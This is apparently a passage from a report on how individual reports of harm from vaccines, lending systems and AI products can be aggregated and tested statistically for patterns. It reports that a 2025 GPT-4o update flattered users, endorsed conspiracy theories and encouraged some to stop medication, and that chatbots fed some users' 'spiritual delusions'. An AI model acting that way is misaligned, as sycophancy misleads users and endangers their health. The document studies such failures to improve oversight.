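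The number of reports alone cannot show whether a product is causing harm. If an illness struck 2 in every 100,000 people each week, about 20 of a million newly vaccinated people would fall ill in the following week by coincidence. Twenty reports would then be no cause for alarm if every case were reported. But if only one case in ten were reported, 20 reports would mean 200 cases, ten times the expected number.

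A 2021 article in *Toxicology Reports*, since retracted, used VAERS to argue that vaccines were linked to sudden infant death, partly because the reported deaths clustered in the days after vaccination. But a parent or doctor is much more likely to report a death the day after a vaccination than one a month later, so the reports would cluster even if vaccines caused no deaths.

Officials can also miss a real harm. A September 2026 investigation in the medical journal The BMJ alleged that US officials knew their method might be missing some harmful effects of COVID vaccines. Tribe (2026), in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring*, notes that other countries had identified rare heart inflammation in early 2021, while US monitoring had not linked it to the vaccines. Gorski (2026), in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*,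 objects that the journal amplified an old anti-vaccine story. People can exaggerate what the reports prove, and the official search can still be too weak.

One known weakness of such searches is masking. Suppose a new vaccine accounts for 100,000 reports, of which 500 mention heart inflammation, and all other vaccines account for 10,000, of which 10 mention it. Heart inflammation is five times as common in reports about the new vaccine as in the others. But an analyst who compares the new vaccine with the whole database is mostly comparing it with itself, and finds a ratio of only 1.08. The same could happen with AI if one chatbot dominated a database of complaints.

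As with complaints about loans and cars, a change in how many people report can also distort the trend. According to History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Injuries Are Real, Rare, and Dwarfed by the Diseases They Prevent* (2026), the government proposed in October 2026 to pay doctors for the time they spend filing VAERS reports. This would probably increase the number of reports even if vaccines became no more harmful.

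### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies have sometimes learned about a fault from social media. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. By April 29, OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

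Dai and colleagues treat the posts as informal reports and show how varied they were. Some users noticed worse answers to quantitative questions, while others posted examples of the chatbot agreeing that the Earth is flat. Some invented absurd or dangerous prompts to see what the chatbot would accept. Deliberate tests like these can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

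OpenAI later explained that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The ratings had therefore helped cause the problem that users' reports exposed. A rating records whether someone liked an answer at the time, and a person who wants to stop taking medication may like being told to stop. A report made later, or by a relative, can record what the answer led to.

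Examples of the flattery spread easily on social media because it affected nearly everyone and screenshots of it were funny or alarming. Dai and colleagues point out that a failure affecting only a few users, or one that is hard to show in a short post, might never attract attention.

Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing partners and relatives whose chatbots had encouraged "spiritual delusions". Many of these cases had lasted for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. The Utah mother had already complained to the FTC in March about her son's experience. No action as decisive as withdrawing the update followed these reports.

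Dai and colleagues suspect that the platforms made a difference, because likes and reposts on X brought many similar complaints to the top of people's feeds, while Reddit threads and magazine articles told individual stories. They also give the simpler explanation that OpenAI could stop the excessive flattery by restoring the previous version but had no quick fix for the delusions.

### Collecting reports about one system

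Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting to avoid relying on what goes viral. Many people report on the same AI system, and an administrator analyzes their reports together. The administrator decides which system to evaluate and which affected people may report, looks for patterns as reports arrive, and acts if a pattern meets a condition chosen in advance. The table adapts three of the paper's examples. A hospital system has tried the second, and the other two are hypothetical.

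| | Loan scoring | AI scribe | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | A nonprofit | The hospital system | OpenAI |
| People who report | Loan applicants | Health workers | Users |
| Contents of a report | Demographic details and a claim of discrimination | Comments, the scribe's text and the worker's edits | The conversation and comments |
| Pattern that leads to action | One group suffers disproportionate harm | The scribe repeats an error that could endanger patients | The model behaves dangerously on a wide scale |
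| Action | Gather evidence for a legal case | Inform the maker and advise clinicians | Restore the previous model and review the tests that missed the problem |

The choice of who may report limits what the administrator can find. If only health workers can report on a scribe, the Australian patient whose record wrongly mentioned psychedelic mushrooms cannot, although she was best able to see the mistake. The Utah mother cannot report either if only users can report on ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues include patients and users' loved ones among the people who could report, and these two cases are good reasons to do so.

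A company that collects reports about its own product can check its logs and fix the fault, but it can also ignore or conceal what it finds. An outside group is freer to publish, but it cannot inspect the system and may run out of money. The outside tool UberCheats, a browser extension for checking gig workers' pay, no longer exists.

Outside groups have had some success with narrower questions. FairFare collected pay data from rideshare drivers, which helped them organize and led to legislation. Mozilla's RegretsReporter collected examples of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that the site's recommendations were disproportionately responsible and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result. Choosing the condition for action in advance makes it harder for an administrator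 to keep asking for more reports when the pattern is embarrassing, though it would not have forced YouTube to act.

### When one group files a third of the reports

Suppose a nonprofit collects reports about a lender's scoring system. One group makes up 20 percent of applicants but files 33 percent of the reports. The table shows two ways this could happen among 10,000 applicants.

| | More harm: the group | More harm: everyone else | Equal harm: the group | Equal harm: everyone else |
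|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 400 (20%) | 800 (10%) | 200 (10%) | 800 (10%) |
| Share of those who report | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The nonprofit could receive the same 60 reports in each of three cases. The system may wrongly refuse members of the group twice as often as other people. It may treat everyone alike, but members of the group may be twice as likely to report, perhaps because a community organization told them about the form. Or more members of the group may report refusals that were correct.

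Only information from outside the reports, such as a survey of refused applicants or a review of the lender's files, could show which explanation is right.

### Testing for unequal harm as reports arrive

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what an administrator can conclude without this information. Suppose a group's share of reports is β times its share of the population, and the administrator assumes that the group files at most b times the average number of reports per harmed person. Under that assumption, the group's rate of harm is at least β/b times the average.

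In the loan example, β is 1.67 because the group files a third of the reports but makes up a fifth of applicants. If the nonprofit assumes that no group over-reports by more than 25 percent, b is 1.25, and the group suffers at least 1.33 times the average harm. If the group might over-report by as much as 67 percent, that lower bound falls to 1, which is consistent with no extra harm. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed limit on over-reporting, which the nonprofit cannot confirm from the reports.

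The administrator must also allow for chance. Among the first few dozen reports, one group may be overrepresented by luck, and someone who checks every day will eventually see an alarming figure even if nothing is wrong. One of the paper's methods deals with this by treating the test as a series of bets.

The nonprofit might want to know whether the group's true share of reports is more than 24 percent, which is 1.2 times its share of applicants. It starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each new report. With a suitable bet size, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.38, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.88. If the group's true share is 24 percent or less, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $10 is at most one in ten. The nonprofit can therefore check as often as it likes and raise an alarm at $10, with at most a 10 percent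 risk of a false alarm.

If the group's true share is 33 percent, the money would typically reach $10 after about 110 reports. Testing many groups at once requires stronger evidence, because any of them could be overrepresented by luck. With 115 groups, the nonprofit would wait for $1,150, which would typically take about 340 reports. (The researchers' method adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive, but the principle is the same.)

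The test requires the administrator to know each group's share of the population. In its basic form, it also assumes that reports arrive independently and that the mix of people reporting stays the same. A news story that prompts one community to report could violate both assumptions. If two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, the test usually detects the larger one first, so small minorities may wait longest.

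### Experiments with vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, a type of heart inflammation, after COVID vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and fed in the reports in the order they arrived. They set β at 2, assuming that no group made mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

The betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241. With β at 3, it still flagged men aged 18 to 29 by April 5. Studies published in 2021 and 2022 confirmed that young men were most at risk. The experiment suggests that officials could have found the affected group early, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated, because the data gave age and sex separately.

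The second experiment used 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders. Dai and colleagues defined harm as being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. Nobody had collected reports, so they simulated them from about 183,000 refused applications. They defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. In one version, financially healthy applicants were the most likely to report. In another, every refused applicant reported. In a third, applicants in the worst financial position were the most likely to report.

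The table shows the betting method's average results over 100 random orderings. "True harm" is how often the first group the method flagged suffered the harm, relative to the average.

| People most likely to report | Reports needed at β = 1.2 | True harm | Reports needed at β = 1.8 | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially healthy applicants | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
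| Applicants in the worst position | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The method found groups that really were worse off, even when many reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. But it needed far more reports with a stricter threshold. If one refused applicant in 20 reported, collecting 638 reports would take more than 12,000 refusals, which a small lender might never reach.

In the same experiment, with β at 1.6 and the least reliable reporters, the groups that a faster method flagged first had suffered only 1.05 times the average harm. This result is out of line with those at neighboring thresholds and may be an error, but an administrator should still check an alarm before accusing anyone. A healthy debt level doesn't prove that a loan refusal was wrong, because the lender may have had other reasons, such as a poor credit history.

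### What people provide and what they get back

A statistical test is only useful if people report, and they are more likely to do so if reporting is safe and worthwhile. Wei and Heim identify seven choices in designing a reporting system:

- whether it is for learning or accountability
- who reports, and to whom
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- whether harm must already have occurred
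- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what happens after a report

Anonymity protects people from retaliation, but it can prevent investigators from asking them for details or replying to them. Confidential reporting is often a better compromise. In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA collects reports and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the rail regulator set up a similar program, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, so confidentiality does not guarantee participation.

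Wei and Heim list information sharing, disclosure, auditing and regulatory action as possible responses to a report, but they don't list replying to the person who sent it as a separate option. Their framework is about what institutions learn and do, so someone designing a reporting system for harmed people would have to add the reply.

Dixon and Frase (2024), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Organizations would have to report some incidents, and members of the public could report what those organizations missed or concealed. Government, industry and nonprofits would use a shared standard so that they could combine their data. The system would give harmed people a recognized role, but its main aim is complete data rather than individual remedies.

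The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is more specific about what a report should contain. Its 29 criteria include the type and severity of harm and the AI system involved. Shared criteria would make reports from different countries easier to compare. But a harmed person may not know which model a company used or what task it performed, so an authority should accept an incomplete report and get the technical details from the company. The framework covers only what information to report, and each country decides what happens next.

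People harmed by AI systems also need to know where to send a report, since few contact a government agency on their own. Wei and Heim give the example of the US Coast Guard, which runs a single contact point that passes reports of spills, rail accidents and other emergencies to the right agency. An equivalent for AI could send a report of sudden braking to the car regulator and a loan complaint to the financial regulator, so people wouldn't need to know which agency handles what.

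### False reports

People could flood a reporting system with false claims, as they already do with online reviews. In the loan example, suppose the group makes up 20 percent of applicants and has filed 20 of 100 genuine reports. Adding 20 false reports from people claiming to belong to the group would raise its share to a third. False reports could also hide a real problem. If the group had filed 33 of 100 genuine reports, 65 false ones from other groups would lower its share to 20 percent.

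The administrator could make false or duplicate reports much harder to submit by asking for the reference number from the refusal letter and accepting only one report per number. For a chatbot, the administrator could ask for part of the conversation and have the company confirm that it took place. People without proof should still be able to report, since a missing document may be part of the harm, but the administrator could analyze their reports separately.

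The administrator can also contact a random sample of the people who reported. If 20 of 120 reports were false, contacting 20 people would give about a 98 percent chance of reaching someone who filed a false one, though the administrator would still have to recognize that the report was false. If many reports arrive at once, the administrator can test whether the pattern remains without them. It should not simply delete them, because an organized campaign can consist entirely of true reports. The FairFare drivers' pay records, for example, were still evidence even though the drivers were organized.

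### Privacy and the lack of an answer

Testing for unequal harm requires data on which groups a person belongs to, but not their name or story. An administrator can therefore keep contact details in a separate file and use them only for checks and replies. The administrator should also avoid publishing figures for very small groups, whose members might be recognizable.

Collecting less information has drawbacks too. VAERS reports do not record race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues could not test whether myocarditis affected some racial groups more than others. Free-text accounts are more informative but harder to anonymize, as researchers found when working with donated chat logs. People who file reports should be able to contribute to the statistics without agreeing to share their accounts.

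Many people who file reports never hear what came of them. In a survey of 1,362 patients who had sent Yellow Cards, Avery and colleagues found that 61 percent wanted feedback on their report, although only a third expected it. Almost 96 percent said they would report again, but they had all already used the scheme, at a time when only 8.5 percent of adults had heard of it.

For *Digital Mental Health Technology*, Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025) held discussions and interviews with 200 people, including users of mental health apps, teenagers and professionals. Most users said they would not report harm from an app because they did not know how, doubted that it would make any difference, or thought it would be too hard while they were unwell. But if a professional had recommended the app, they would probably tell that person.

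A Yellow Card does not lead to treatment or compensation for the person who sends it. Humphreys and colleagues compare sending one to giving blood, because people do both to help others. Helping others may be enough for someone with a mild side effect, but a person in crisis needs help first. The form could direct people to support and to any complaint process, and let them choose whether to hear about the results. If the administrator later finds a pattern, it could tell everyone whose report contributed. Dai and colleagues include this kind of contact among their design options.

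Participants in the study wanted a single channel for good and bad feedback, with a link to the Yellow Card scheme where necessary. They also suggested that apps ask users from time to time whether anything was wrong. These prompts could reach people who would never look for a form. But someone who trusts a chatbot completely may answer that everything is fine, so relatives need their own way to report problems.

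### Where people can report AI now

Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that, to their knowledge, no public system for aggregating individual reports about AI was in mainstream use. This is right for general chatbots and loan scoring, but some regulated products have systems that come close. NHTSA already combines owners' complaints about driving software and can demand the manufacturer's records. MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* lists software, apps and artificial intelligence among the medical devices the scheme covers, and anyone can report a problem with them. Doctors can report faults such as false positives and false negatives, according to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors.

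The Yellow Card scheme covers only some of the AI tools that people use for their health. NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies* explains that an app claiming to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition can count as a medical device, while other apps count as wellbeing or lifestyle products. A general chatbot that makes no medical claims would probably fall outside the scheme, even if someone talks to it about suicide every night.

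The newer official channels for AI are less complete. The laws behind the Texas and California channels do not set a number or pattern of public reports that would require officials to investigate. AI companies can analyze user ratings and complaints, but unless they publish their methods, outsiders can't tell how many people have reported the same harm or what it would take for a company to act.
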